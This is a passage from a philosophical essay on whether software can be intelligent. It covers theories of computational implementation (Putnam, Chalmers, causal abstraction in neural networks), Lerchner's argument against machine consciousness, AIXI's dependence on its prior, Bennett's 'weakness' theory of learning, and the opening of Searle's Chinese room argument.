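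The rock fails this test even for the changes it went through. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:01, the rock would have entered a state not in the table. Putnam argued that the rock's state in one minute, together with everything acting on the rock during the next minute, determined its state in that next minute. Chalmers replies that Putnam cannot use information about what acts on the rock, since doing so comes close to assuming the result.

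The rock's failure is easier to see with inputs. Suppose the automaton has a button that switches it between A and B, and that it stays in its current state unless the button is pressed. Someone presses the button at the end of each of the first three minutes, so the automaton goes A, B, A, B. Let a tap on the rock count as a press, and suppose the rock is tapped at the same three moments. The table still fits. But if nobody had tapped the rock at the end of the second minute, the automaton would have stayed in B. A tap makes hardly any difference to a rock, so the rock would still have gone on to p3, which the table labels A, or to a slightly different state that the table leaves out. A push-button lamp passes this test, because pressing its button at any time switches it between on and off, and it otherwise stays as it is.

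Putnam's table therefore reproduces a single run of the automaton, which Chalmers calls a trace. A film of a chess game likewise reproduces every move, but it cannot respond to a different one.

Chalmers then shows how Putnam could repair the argument. Suppose an object contains a clock and a dial. The clock is a part that goes through the same series of states whatever happens around it, and the dial is a part that stays wherever someone sets it. Suppose also that the automaton has two further states, C and D, which alternate but never occur in this run. When the dial is on 1, we label the clock's successive states A, B, A, B. When it is on 2, we label them C, D, C, D. If the object had started in C, it would then have gone to D, so it meets all the automaton's requirements, including those about what would have happened from states that never occurred. Most objects contain something that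 can serve as a clock and a dial, so Putnam was nearly right about automata without inputs. Chalmers takes this to show only that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, since they just go through a fixed sequence and then perhaps repeat it.

If the automaton takes inputs, the trick needs an extra part that records every input so far. The record determines which state the automaton would be in, so an observer can label each possible record with that state. For example, one machine might output 0 whatever number anyone types in, while another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 regardless. With a dial and a record of its inputs, the first machine implements the second one too. Chalmers calls this "quite counterintuitive" but accepts it for automata of this kind.

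Chalmers's solution is to use automata whose states have parts. The state of a *combinatorial state automaton* is a list of values, much like the squares on a Turing machine's tape, and the next value of each part depends on the values of the others. To implement one, an object must have a separate physical region for each part, and the regions must affect one another as the rules require, including in combinations that never come up. An object could still cheat if each part recorded the previous contents of every part, but with only three parts it would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large after 100 steps. Although we could never meet such an object, Chalmers still counts the possibility as a gap in his definition, because he thinks that the object, if it could exist, wouldn't really be running the program.

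He also worries that the requirement for separate regions is too strict. Ordinary computers move data around in memory, so a variable may have no fixed place of its own. This matters when researchers look for algorithms inside neural networks.

### Do unused possibilities matter?

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answered Chalmers by defending a weaker claim than Putnam's. Bishop argued that, over a limited period, every open physical system implements the trace of an automaton's run. Chalmers can agree with that, but they disagree about whether a trace is enough for whatever mental life a program is supposed to produce.

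Chalmers's opponents have a serious point about consciousness, which the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised in 1989. If somebody blocks a part of a machine that sits idle throughout a run, the machine would no longer have responded correctly to other inputs, so by Chalmers's standard it no longer implements the same automaton. Yet everything that happens during the run is the same. It would be strange if an experience vanished because of damage to a part that wasn't doing anything. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) lists this among 14 objections to the idea that digital systems could be conscious.

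The point doesn't apply to intelligence, because an ability is largely what a system would do in situations it hasn't met. A trace of the steps it actually took therefore can't have an ability. If someone deletes the endgame routines from a chess program while it is still playing the opening, its moves so far are the same, but it has become a worse chess player.

Under Chalmers's test, a single object can run several programs at once. The philosopher Oron Shagrir argues that this is also true of other theories of implementation, and that if running the right automaton is enough for a mind, one object might have several minds. Chalmers accepts this consequence and gives the example of a powerful computer running two AI programs. The consequence is much less worrying than Putnam's conclusion, because few objects can run a given complex program.

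### Mechanisms and interventions

Other philosophers think the complaint about artificial states was right. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) describes and then criticises these philosophers' approach, the mechanistic account. A mechanism is an organised set of parts whose activities together produce something, as the parts of a heart produce pumping. Gualtiero Piccinini holds that a computer is a mechanism that manipulates digits, which are physical states that the mechanism's own organisation distinguishes. On his account, nobody has to interpret the digits for the mechanism to compute.

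In a circuit that uses 5 volts, for example, 4.9 volts and 5.1 volts have the same effect on the next transistor, while 0.1 volts has a different effect, so the circuit itself groups the first two together. Nothing in or around the rock responds to p1 and p3 in one way and to p2 and p4 in another, so that grouping exists only in the observer's table. David Kaplan and Carl Craver add that, to explain a system, a computational account has to map onto the system's actual parts and what they do.

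Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, turn the demand for matching causes into a test that researchers can carry out on neural networks. They describe both the program and the machine as sets of variables with rules for how each depends on others. The machine implements the program if there are translations τ and ω such that

τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*)).

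Here *L* is the machine, *H* is the program, and *i* is an intervention on the machine, such as forcing some neurons to take certain values. The map ω translates that intervention into a change to the program's variables, and τ translates the machine's resulting state into a state of the program. Intervening on the machine and then translating its state should give the same program state as translating the intervention and then running the program with that change.

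Their main example is a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and animals. The player sees two pairs of pictures and says whether the pairs are alike, meaning that either both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Suppose a neural network sees two diamonds, followed by a smiling face and a frowning face. The correct answer is no, because only the first pair matches. Researchers then take the part of the network that seems to hold the result for the first pair and replace its activity with activity from a run in which the first pair didn't match. If the network implements the algorithm, its answer should change to yes, since both pairs now count as mismatched.

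Geiger and other colleagues had found no group of neurons that behaved this way in a trained network that solved the puzzle. They found the algorithm when they instead treated weighted mixtures of the neurons' activity as the variables. This linear translation amounts to rotating the axes for measuring the network's activity. It seems a modest liberty, but it raises the question of which translations to allow.

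### When every network runs every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test becomes trivial if there is no limit on the translations, because any network that solves a task then implements any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as finite texts can, that no layer loses information about the input, and that every layer has states that would lead to each possible output. It also assumes that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

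Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of small language models. The models had to complete sentences in which, for instance, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right answer is Juana. The algorithm picks a name based on the order in which the names appear. Only the larger models learned the task in training. But when they trained a flexible translation to fit the algorithm, the match was perfect even for models whose weights were still random and which couldn't do the task.

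An untrained network can match the algorithm because the translation does the computation. The network scrambles a sentence but keeps its information, so a complex enough translation can find the names and set the network's activity to produce the desired answer. In the largest model, an elaborate translation matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training. Simpler translations did so only later in training, and linear ones came close only when training was complete. The simplicity of the translation is therefore some indication of how much of the algorithm the network itself carries out.

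The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn its translations from limited data. The translations use complete information about the network, which Sutter and colleagues compare to extreme overfitting. For one of the algorithms they tried on the picture puzzle, the match stayed at about 50%, which is what guessing between the two possible answers would give. They suspect that the network they used as a translation was too small.

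According to Geiger and colleagues, this triviality argument is even stronger than Putnam's and probably applies to earlier causal accounts too. The translations preserve the "would have" statements that Chalmers wanted. He also required each variable to have its own physical region, which would rule out the translations because they spread each variable across a whole layer of neurons. But that requirement would also rule out the trained network that solved the picture puzzle, because its variables were mixtures of the same neurons. A mechanistic philosopher can insist that variables correspond to real parts of the network, but then has to say which mixtures count as real parts.

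Even so, the theorem doesn't revive the argument about the rock, because it covers only networks that already give the right answers, and a rock gives none. It does revive Putnam's smaller claim that the right behaviour guarantees the right program. This is only a small problem for the idea that software can be intelligent, since two systems that would give the same answers to every possible question are equally capable. It is more serious for attempts to explain a system's ability by naming the algorithm it runs.

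Geiger and colleagues respond that even the contrived cases count as implementation in a minimal sense. To explain only one fixed behaviour of one system, they find it hard to see what more is needed. But researchers usually also want to predict what a system will do in new situations, and not every true claim of implementation helps with that. A child who solves the puzzle by comparing pairs should also be able to solve it with arrows, if she can tell up from down. A translation fitted to the old pictures gives no reason to expect this. In a study they cite, variables found with linear translations helped predict how language models would handle changed versions of a task, such as a question about prices in Turkish lira rather than Canadian dollars.

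This makes the choice of program depend partly on what observers want to explain, as someone who agrees with Searle might object. But once observers have asked for predictions, which translation predicts well depends on the network and not on their choice.

### Lerchner's abstraction fallacy

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind uses the observer to argue for a more ambitious conclusion, that no program could ever make a machine conscious. His argument runs roughly as follows.

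1. Computation works on a finite set of distinct symbols, such as 0 and 1.
2. The physical processes in machines and living things are continuous. They can settle into stable states, but they don't come divided into symbols.
3. Something must therefore divide the physical states into symbols and give them meanings. Lerchner calls this *alphabetisation* and calls whoever does it the *mapmaker*.
4. A mapmaker needs concepts, and concepts come from experience, so the mapmaker must already be conscious.
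5. Computation therefore depends on a conscious mapmaker and cannot produce the mapmaker's experience.

The "abstraction fallacy" is the mistake of treating a description of a physical process as the process itself. As Lerchner presents them, functionalists think that physics gives rise to computation, which gives rise to consciousness. His own order is physics, consciousness, concepts and then computation.

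The argument depends mostly on the third premise. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts in a circuit is a physical change, but it doesn't change the computation if both voltages count as the same symbol. Lerchner thinks a mapmaker must have decided that they do. He also imagines a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. One person may interpret the series as a melody, another as the same melody backwards and a third as stock prices, and nothing in the device makes one interpretation more correct than the others.

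Meaning does seem to come from outside in this example, since the states of a device that has never had any contact with a stock exchange can hardly represent prices on their own. But grouping states is different from giving the groups a meaning. If the next transistor responds to 2.0 and 2.1 volts in the same way, the circuit has already grouped them, whether or not anyone is watching. Lerchner grants that stable states belong to the machine, and if the machine's parts respond only to the groups, it is hard to see what grouping is left for the mapmaker to do. His melody device is also much like Putnam's rock, since it has one fixed sequence and no inputs. If it had a keyboard, each interpretation would have to fit what the device would do for every key. A melody and a series of prices might still share a structure, but then the two sides would disagree only about what the numbers represent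 and could agree on how the device processes them.

The fourth premise assumes much of what Lerchner wants to prove. He argues that a program could group images of red things and still lack the concept of red, because it has never experienced red. A functionalist would deny that experience is something separate that the program still needs. Lerchner also has to explain where the mapmaker comes from. To avoid putting a little reader inside the brain, he says that a living body's metabolism filters its surroundings into discrete states. If metabolism can do this without a prior mapmaker, he needs a further reason why a circuit couldn't.

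### Vehicle causality and content causality

Lerchner supports the argument by distinguishing two ways a symbol might cause something to happen. The *vehicle* is the physical item, such as a voltage, and the *content* is what it stands for. In a computer, Lerchner says, all the causation is vehicle causality. A logic gate switches because the voltage has crossed a threshold, and it would switch in the same way if the symbol stood for nothing. He thinks conscious beings also have content causality, in which a pain itself makes someone say "I am in pain". In his view, the pain can do this because the experience is part of the body's physical state.

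But a neuron, too, fires when the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold. If pain can have effects in a brain because it consists in some physical organisation there, a functionalist can say the same about pain in a chip. Lerchner would answer that the chip has the wrong kind of physics, but the distinction between vehicle and content doesn't establish that by itself.

Vehicle causality, in which physical states have effects through their physical properties rather than their meanings, is enough for intelligence as long as those states change in ways that match what they represent. A calculator's gates respond only to voltages, but it gives 56 for 7 × 8 because engineers arranged the gates to produce that answer. Explaining this doesn't require the meaning of "seven" to exert a force on the circuit. Training does something similar for a language model.

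### Does a real mechanism still need a mapmaker?

Bishop and Nasuto extend Lerchner's argument to the mechanistic account. They argue that if two different machines can run the same program, the program is an abstract type to which both belong. Mechanistic philosophers put stricter conditions on membership, but somebody still has to decide which machines qualify. Kaplan and Craver's requirement improves the description of a machine, but the description is still distinct from the machine itself. Appealing to evolution, as the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski does for brains, does not help either, because natural selection favours mechanisms that help an animal survive, and several computational descriptions may fit the same mechanism.

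Their clearest example, from Spencer and colleagues (2013), is a two-input gate that outputs 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means "true", this is an AND gate, because the output is true only when both inputs are. If 0 volts means "true", the same gate computes OR, because the output is true whenever either input is. As with Müller's string of digits, nothing in the device determines which reading is correct.

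This is correct, but it gives an observer only a little freedom, far less than Putnam's claim that a rock runs every program would require. Someone who swapped "true" and "false" throughout server A would only rename its states. Each pattern of voltages would still lead to the same next pattern, and the user would see the same letters on the screen. Bishop and Nasuto themselves note that the number of functions an observer can consistently assign to a system falls as the system becomes more complex.

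The argument about types is weaker. Two keys cut from different metals can have the same shape, so the shape is abstract in this sense. But whether a key has that shape, and so opens the lock, doesn't depend on how anyone classifies keys.

Two other papers from 2026 try to identify the physical facts that determine what a system computes. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, distinguish three relations that people often confuse. A computer *simulates* a storm if observers interpret its numbers as wind and pressure. It *implements* a computation if its states change as the computation requires, across the whole range of inputs and disturbances. It *intrinsically realises* the computation if, in addition, each group of physical states makes a real difference to how the system responds when disturbed. With a clever code, a system might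 implement a computation without intrinsically realising it. Requiring intrinsic realisation would exclude the rock, and it gives a principled reason to distrust translations that themselves perform the computation credited to the network.

Kanai and Ma conclude that if consciousness depends on a system's own causal organisation, then anything with the relevant organisation is conscious, even if people call it a simulation. They don't claim that any present computer has this organisation. They argue that someone who denies that a simulation could be conscious has to name the organisation it lacks.

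Dehghani (2026), in *Autonomous Physical Computation*, complains that the mechanistic account remains too descriptive and proposes a condition on how a system changes over time:

Π(*F*(*x*)) = *G*(Π(*x*)).

*F* takes the physical state *x* to the next one, Π labels each physical state with an abstract state, and *G* is the program's rule. The condition requires physical states with the same label to lead to states that share a label. Putnam's rock meets it for four minutes, since p1 and p3, which share a label, lead to p2 and p4, which are both labelled B. Dehghani also requires the labelled states to be physically well separated, so that the transitions survive small disturbances. The rock fails this requirement, which transistors are built to meet.

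Dehghani says a system computes autonomously only if one of its internal states also selects what it does next. He applies this test to a droplet bouncing on a vibrating bath of liquid. The droplet makes waves that store a trace of its path, and their slope then steers it. It can retrace its path and erase the waves, but only when an experimenter shifts the timing of its bounces, so Dehghani doesn't count it as an autonomous computer. In an ordinary computer, a value in memory can determine which instruction comes next. Part of the machine responds to the value as the kind of value it is, without needing a conscious reader to interpret it.

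Both proposals allow a machine to have more than one correct description. Descriptions of server A in terms of transistors, arithmetic and a language model may all be true. But they are compatible with one another, and the rock satisfies none of them.

### Competence without consciousness

Even if Lerchner is right, his argument doesn't limit how well a program could do mathematics, plan an experiment or persuade someone. His conclusion is about consciousness, and he expects highly capable artificial general intelligence to arrive as a "non-sentient tool". He doesn't think consciousness requires biology, and an artificial system with the right physical make-up might have it, but he thinks neither a more complex program nor a robot body would produce it.

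Lerchner's own comparisons help to show why. He points out that a mechanical heart does only part of what a living heart does, because it releases no hormones. But it does pump blood, which shows that a machine can pump. He also observes that a computer simulating photosynthesis makes no glucose. Glucose is a substance, and calculation can't produce it. But when a computer solves an equation, it does produce a solution, which an engineer can use to build a bridge. Lerchner's argument would place a limit on intelligence only if experience were part of the definition of "intelligent", and the usual definitions of superintelligence don't include it.

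## Whether software has a level of intelligence apart from its hardware

Lerchner's argument leaves open how capable a program might become. The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett addresses capability directly in his doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025). He criticizes AI researchers for treating a program as a mind with its own level of intelligence, regardless of the computer it runs on. He calls this "computational dualism", after Descartes, who thought that the mind acted on the body through the pineal gland. In the modern version, the program takes the place of the mind and the computer takes the place of the gland. Bennett argues that because the computer determines what a program does, nobody can say how intelligent the program is without also saying what runs it.

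His argument starts from a mathematical theory of ideal intelligence. The theory is a good test case because it defines intelligence exactly and describes an agent that is supposed to be as intelligent as possible.

### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure

The theory measures how simple something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million repetitions of "01" are simple in this sense, because one line of code prints them. The shortest program for a million random digits usually has to contain nearly all of them. Mathematicians call this length the Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*:

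*K*(*x*) = min { |*p*| : *U*(*p*) = *x* }.

Here *U* is a universal Turing machine, *p* is a program that makes *U* print *x*, and |*p*| is the program's length in bits.

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff used this idea to turn Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations, into a rule for prediction. Solomonoff induction considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives each hypothesis *h* a weight proportional to 2^(−*K*(*h*)). A hypothesis whose shortest program is ten bits longer therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight. New data eliminate the hypotheses that predicted wrongly, and the forecast is a weighted average of the rest. No computer can do this exactly, because no general procedure can find the shortest program, but it can serve as an ideal.

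In 2000, Marcus Hutter extended the rule from prediction to action. At each step, his imaginary agent, AIXI, takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward over the long run.

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure is roughly

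Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(ν)) *V*(π, ν),

where π is a policy (an agent's rule for choosing actions), ν is an environment, *V* is the reward the policy can expect there, and the sum covers all computable environments. If there were only two environments, with weights ½ and ¼, a policy that earned 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second would score 0.5. AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction, provided that the agent and the measure use the same universal machine.

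### A small cost in prediction and a large one in action

Bennett explains why the choice of machine matters by comparing two programming languages, one of which has a built-in command for the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on). A program for the first hundred takes a few characters in that language and several lines in the other. But the difference in length has a limit, because putting a translator from one language to the other in front of a program adds the same number of bits whatever the program does.

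The choice of machine has a limited effect on prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that the number of mistakes Solomonoff induction makes on a computable sequence of 0s and 1s is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. A different machine can therefore add only a constant number of mistakes. A predictor may start with bad expectations, but it sees the next digit whatever it guessed, so it can use the data to correct them.

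An agent loses this protection because its actions affect what it sees. Leike and Hutter prove this by constructing a "dogmatic prior". They take any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and choose a universal machine that gives one particular environment a very short program. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy. If the agent ever deviates, it receives zero reward forever.

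Suppose AIXI initially assigns 99% probability to this environment and 1% to the usual mixture of environments. Any departure from doing nothing then has an expected reward of at most 0.01, because the reward is zero in this environment and at most 1 in the mixture. If the expected reward from doing nothing is 0.05, AIXI does nothing. After a thousand steps it still assigns 99% probability to this environment, because both hypotheses predicted everything it observed equally well. It could discover that it was wrong only by doing something other than nothing.

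It follows that AIXI with a badly chosen machine can score as close as we like to the lowest possible score. Leike and Hutter title this corollary "Some AIXIs are Stupid". If the measure uses the badly chosen machine instead, doing nothing can score almost as well as any policy could. The bad machine need not be very different from an ordinary one. By their formula, a program for the ordinary machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run on the bad machine in the 99% example. A 7-bit difference would cause a predictor to make only a few more mistakes, but it can eliminate nearly all of an agent's achievable score.

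A dogmatic AIXI can even do worse than chance at guessing binary digits. Leike and Hutter describe one that gets only every third digit right because it believes that guessing differently would ruin its future rewards. An agent that cared only about the next reward would not have this problem, because beliefs about later rewards wouldn't affect its guesses.

Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that sometimes tried things just to learn what they do would discover that nothing terrible happened. Tor Lattimore has designed an agent whose average performance approaches the best possible whichever machine it starts with. But it has to keep trying actions that it expects to be dangerous or to bring very low reward, and some environments contain traps it can't escape.

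### Program, interpreter and world

Bennett treats this result as a symptom of a more general problem. In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a short survey of the field, he writes the success of an AI system as *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)), where *f*₁ is the program, *f*₂ is the hardware that interprets it, and *f*₃ is the world, including the people who judge the result. Changing *f*₂ or *f*₃ can change the outcome while *f*₁ stays the same, so he considers it pointless to make claims about success based on *f*₁ alone.

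A simple game shows what he means. A lamp lights up red or green ten times, and the player scores a point each time they press the button of the same colour. Program P outputs 0 for red and 1 for green, program Q does the opposite, and program R starts out like P but reverses its outputs whenever it fails to score. Interpreter A connects 0 to the red button and 1 to the green one, and interpreter B swaps them.

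| Program | Score with interpreter A | Score with interpreter B |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 10 |
| R | 10 | 9 |

Bennett is right that nobody can say whether P or Q is better at the game without knowing how the buttons are wired. But the wiring matters much less for R, because R learns from its mistakes. R still depends on its interpreter to some extent, and it would score nothing if someone cut the wires. Even so, once someone has specified which interpreters count, it makes sense to say that R does well with more of them than P does, and this is a fact about the two programs.

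The obvious remedy is to score the program and the machine together, so that P with A scores 10 and P with B scores 0. Bennett recommends something like this when he says that we should judge the whole system. Nothing in the argument prevents the whole system from being superintelligent, and its makers would presumably have checked that the program works on the machine.

Leike and Hutter's result is also less closely connected to hardware than it seems. The universal machine in AIXI determines what the agent expects before it has seen anything. It is not a physical computer, and a programmer could write the same expectations into a simplified AIXI on a laptop or a supercomputer. Better chips wouldn't make a dogmatic agent less dogmatic. Leike and Hutter showed that an agent's score depends on how well its initial expectations match the environments that the examiner considers likely. In Bennett's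 notation, that is mostly a relation between *f*₁ and *f*₃.

### Does the hardware change the computation?

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) appears to contradict Bennett. One objection to the paper is that computers have bodies too. Ma and Narayanan reply that all modern computers are Turing machines, so their physical form does not influence their computations, and different hardware would produce the same final result.

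The two positions are compatible because they are about different things. Ma and Narayanan are right that program P's computation is the same with either interpreter, since it produces the same 0s and 1s, and Bennett is right that different buttons get pressed. Ma and Narayanan's reply works against the view that a program becomes intelligent just because a computer takes up space, but it doesn't show that hardware is irrelevant to performance.

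Their reply also leaves out time and memory, which are unlimited for a Turing machine but not for a real computer. If a program takes a day to prove a theorem on one server, it will take just under three years to find the same proof on a server that is a thousand times slower. On a server with too little memory, it will never find the proof. In a timed game of chess, the same program may win on the faster server and lose on the slower one. Most people would count at least some of these as differences in ability.

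Bennett defines intelligence as efficient adaptation, so the more intelligent of two systems learns to do the same things from fewer examples and with less energy. Two servers that run the same learning program correctly need exactly the same number of examples, even if one is much slower, but they may use very different amounts of energy. So by one of Bennett's two measures, the number of examples needed, a program performs the same on any reliable computer.

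Bennett's more interesting argument for why hardware matters is that living things adapt more efficiently than AI because they leave much of the adapting to their lower levels, down to single cells. In a computer, the software learns while the circuits mostly stay as they were made. He compares this to the difference between Python, which is convenient but slow, and a language closer to the machine. If he is right, engineers who let hardware adapt as well might build systems that learn much more efficiently. But his argument doesn't rule out a very capable program running on fixed hardware.

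Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, drew a related distinction in 2022 between "immortal" and "mortal" computation. He calls ordinary computation immortal because a program or a set of weights can outlast the machine it runs on. In mortal computation, a system would learn to exploit the quirks of one piece of hardware, so what it learned would be useless on any other. Bennett objects that no computation is immortal, because software is a state of hardware, there are only finitely many devices, and copying a program creates a new instance "as mortal as the last".

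That is true of each running process, but Hinton's distinction is about whether an ability can move between machines. If server A burns down, the company can load the same weights onto server B and give its customers the same help. Bennett's claim fits Hinton's mortal computers much better, because weights adjusted to the peculiarities of one chip would have no level of performance apart from that chip. Current language models run on digital chips, which engineers design so that such peculiarities make very little difference.

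### Weakness instead of simplicity

Bennett also proposes a theory that describes program, hardware and surroundings together. He presents it as a form of pancomputationalism, the view that everything computes, but its main idea is easy to follow without that assumption. The theory replaces simplicity, which depends on the language a rule is written in, with "weakness", which depends on how much a rule leaves open.

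Take a room with a door and a lamp. It has four possible states:

1. The door is shut and the lamp is on.
2. The door is shut and the lamp is off.
3. The door is open and the lamp is on.
4. The door is open and the lamp is off.

A system's *vocabulary* is the set of conditions that its body can register or bring about, and each condition is a set of states. Suppose the vocabulary contains only *a* = {1, 2}, meaning that the door is shut, and *b* = {1, 3}, meaning that the lamp is on. A *statement* is any selection of these conditions that can hold together, which means that they share at least one state. A statement's *completions* are all the statements that contain everything in it, including itself, and together they form its *extension*. The more completions a statement has, the weaker it is.

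| Statement | States in which it holds | Completions | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| { } (no condition) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | { }, {*a*}, {*b*}, {*a*, *b*} | 4 |
| {*a*} | 1, 2 | {*a*}, {*a*, *b*} | 2 |
| {*b*} | 1, 3 | {*b*}, {*a*, *b*} | 2 |
| {*a*, *b*} | 1 | {*a*, *b*} | 1 |

Suppose a system must keep a cat indoors and has learned from a single evening, when the lamp was on and shutting the door was correct. Two policies fit that evening: {*a*}, keep the door shut, and {*a*, *b*}, keep the door shut and the lamp on. The empty statement is weaker than both, but it allows an open door, so it fails to keep the cat in. Under Bennett's rule, the system chooses {*a*} because it has two completions and {*a*, *b*} has only one. Bennett sums up the rule as "Explanations should be no more specific than necessary." If the bulb fails the next evening, the system can still follow {*a*}.

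He tested it on binary addition and multiplication by comparing a system that chose the weakest rule that fitted its examples with one that chose the simplest. The thesis's abstract reports that the first system generalised at 110% to 500% of the rate of the second, or 1.1 to 5 times the rate. His survey instead describes an improvement of 110% to 500%, which would be 2.1 to 6 times the rate. The advantage was greatest when there were few examples. These results are encouraging for a rule of learning, but binary arithmetic is very different from the tasks people associate with superintelligence.

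In the room, {*a*} is also shorter than {*a*, *b*}, so Ockham's razor would have led to the same choice. Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, proposes a reason why the two rules so often agree. A body has a finite vocabulary, so it can express more widely useful rules if those rules take short forms, and natural selection favours bodies that can express many of them. People have a short phrase for shutting a door but none for shutting a door while a lamp is on. On this account, simplicity is useful in practice only because it usually goes with weakness.

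But weakness depends on the vocabulary, much as simplicity depends on the language. Adding a third item to the room's vocabulary, *c* = {1}, which holds only when the door is shut and the lamp is on, gives {*a*} and {*c*} four completions each. The rule then no longer selects {*a*} over {*c*}, although {*a*} holds in two states and {*c*} in only one. If the vocabulary has an item for every possible set of the four states, {*a*} has 248 completions and {*c*} has 128, so the rule selects {*a*} again. Bennett can fairly say that a system's vocabulary is a physical fact about it, whereas theorists choose a universal machine as they please. Even so, weakness is a good guide only for a system with a suitable vocabulary.

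### An upper bound without a number

Bennett's upper bound on intelligence allows for this by covering the choice of vocabulary as well as the choice of policy. For a given task, the best possible learner has a vocabulary in which the weakest correct policy is as weak as possible, and it adopts that policy. A vocabulary with an item for every set of states would always be good enough, but no real system could have one, because a physical system of limited size and energy can hold only a finite amount of information. A very large vocabulary would also make tasks too hard to compute. Bennett concludes that artificial general intelligence will be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed.

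The bound rests on a proof that the weakest correct policy is the most likely to generalise, and the proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely. Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024), in *Why Is Anything Conscious?*, describe this assumption as "maximally uninformative", but real tasks are not equally likely. If most cats stayed indoors only when the door was shut and the lamp was on, {*a*, *b*} would generalise better than {*a*}, and a system that expected this would learn faster than one that followed Bennett's rule. The world has many regularities that a learner could expect, such as that objects go on existing when nobody is looking at them and that heavy things fall. A system with the right expectations could therefore do better than the supposed upper bound. The assumption about tasks plays the same part in Bennett's theory as the universal machine does in AIXI, and people can reasonably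 dispute it for the same reason.

The bound limits how well any system can generalise from a given set of examples. It applies to brains as well as computers, since both hold a finite amount of information. Nobody has worked out how far below it humans are, so even if the assumption is correct, the bound doesn't tell us how intelligent a machine could be compared with a person. Bennett's machines are more limited than AIXI, which nobody could have built, but they could still be far more capable than any human, in which case it is hard to see why they would be safer.

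The theory also requires less of a body than its language suggests. Bennett counts every physical thing as a body, including a computer, whose vocabulary consists of the states its hardware can be in. He insists on physical instantiation, which server A has without cameras or arms. He doesn't treat hardware as the bottom level, because the laws of physics determine what a chip does, just as the chip determines what a program does. He offers his results to help people who want to build artificial superintelligence.

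Bennett's more recent work keeps the preference for weak rules but is mainly about consciousness. *No Selves, No Consciousness* argues that systems that learn this way develop increasingly elaborate models of themselves, and that human-like consciousness depends on these models. *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time* (Bennett, 2026) argues that whether a machine is conscious depends on when it computes things as well as on what it computes. If a processor works on the ingredients of an experience in turn, they may all occur within the same second but never all at once. This timing might matter if experience has to be simultaneous, but it makes no difference to the quality of a chess move, which a computer can find by examining one line of play after another.

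## Whether following a mechanical procedure can amount to intelligence

Examining one line of play after another is a mechanical procedure, so a person could do it on paper. In the 1940s Alan Turing wrote a chess program for what he called a paper machine, a person following written instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that this person need not know how to play chess, or even that the symbols on the paper are chess moves. An opponent in the next room might still think they were facing a keen player.

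Some philosophers have argued from cases like this that a machine could produce intelligent-looking results without understanding or intelligence. Others have used a theorem of logic to argue that no mechanical procedure could match human mathematicians. The first kind of argument, if it succeeds, may affect only how we should describe a machine, while the second would show that there is a limit to what a machine can do.

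### AI as a function and AI as an entity

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, distinguished weak AI, which treats the computer as a useful tool for studying the mind, from strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. Morgan (2018), in *Yesterday's tomorrow today*, observes that people now use the terms more broadly. Weak AI means AI as a function, or what a machine does, while strong AI means AI as an entity with purposes, awareness or a mind of its own.

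In 2016, an expert panel at Stanford University adopted a functional definition from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, in which intelligence enables an entity to "function appropriately and with foresight in its environment". On this definition, a calculator and a human brain differ in scale, speed, autonomy and generality, but not in kind. Morgan objects that this sets aside the question of what kind of thing is functioning. He makes a similar complaint about Legg and Hutter, who based their definition on what most of about 70 existing definitions had in common. It left out good sense and judgement, which some psychologists had thought important.

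Leaving out judgement matters less than Morgan suggests, because poor judgement shows up in what a system does. A financial adviser who lacks judgement loses people's money. Awareness is different, since two advisers might give equally good advice even if only one was aware of anything. Morgan is right that this difference can matter outside philosophy. When an autonomous machine harms someone, a court may need to know whether the decision originated in the machine or the machine only carried it out. But whether software could outperform every human scientist is a question about what the software can do.

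### Searle's Chinese room

Searle's immediate target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that he hadn't eaten the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so, because the programmers had supplied general information about restaurants. Supporters of strong AI held that the program literally understood the story.

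Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules identify Chinese symbols only by their shapes and tell him which ones to hand back in response to others. He doesn't know that the writing consists of background information, a story and questions, or that he is handing back the answers. With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument roughly as follows.

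1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes anything that runs it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run this program without coming to understand Chinese.
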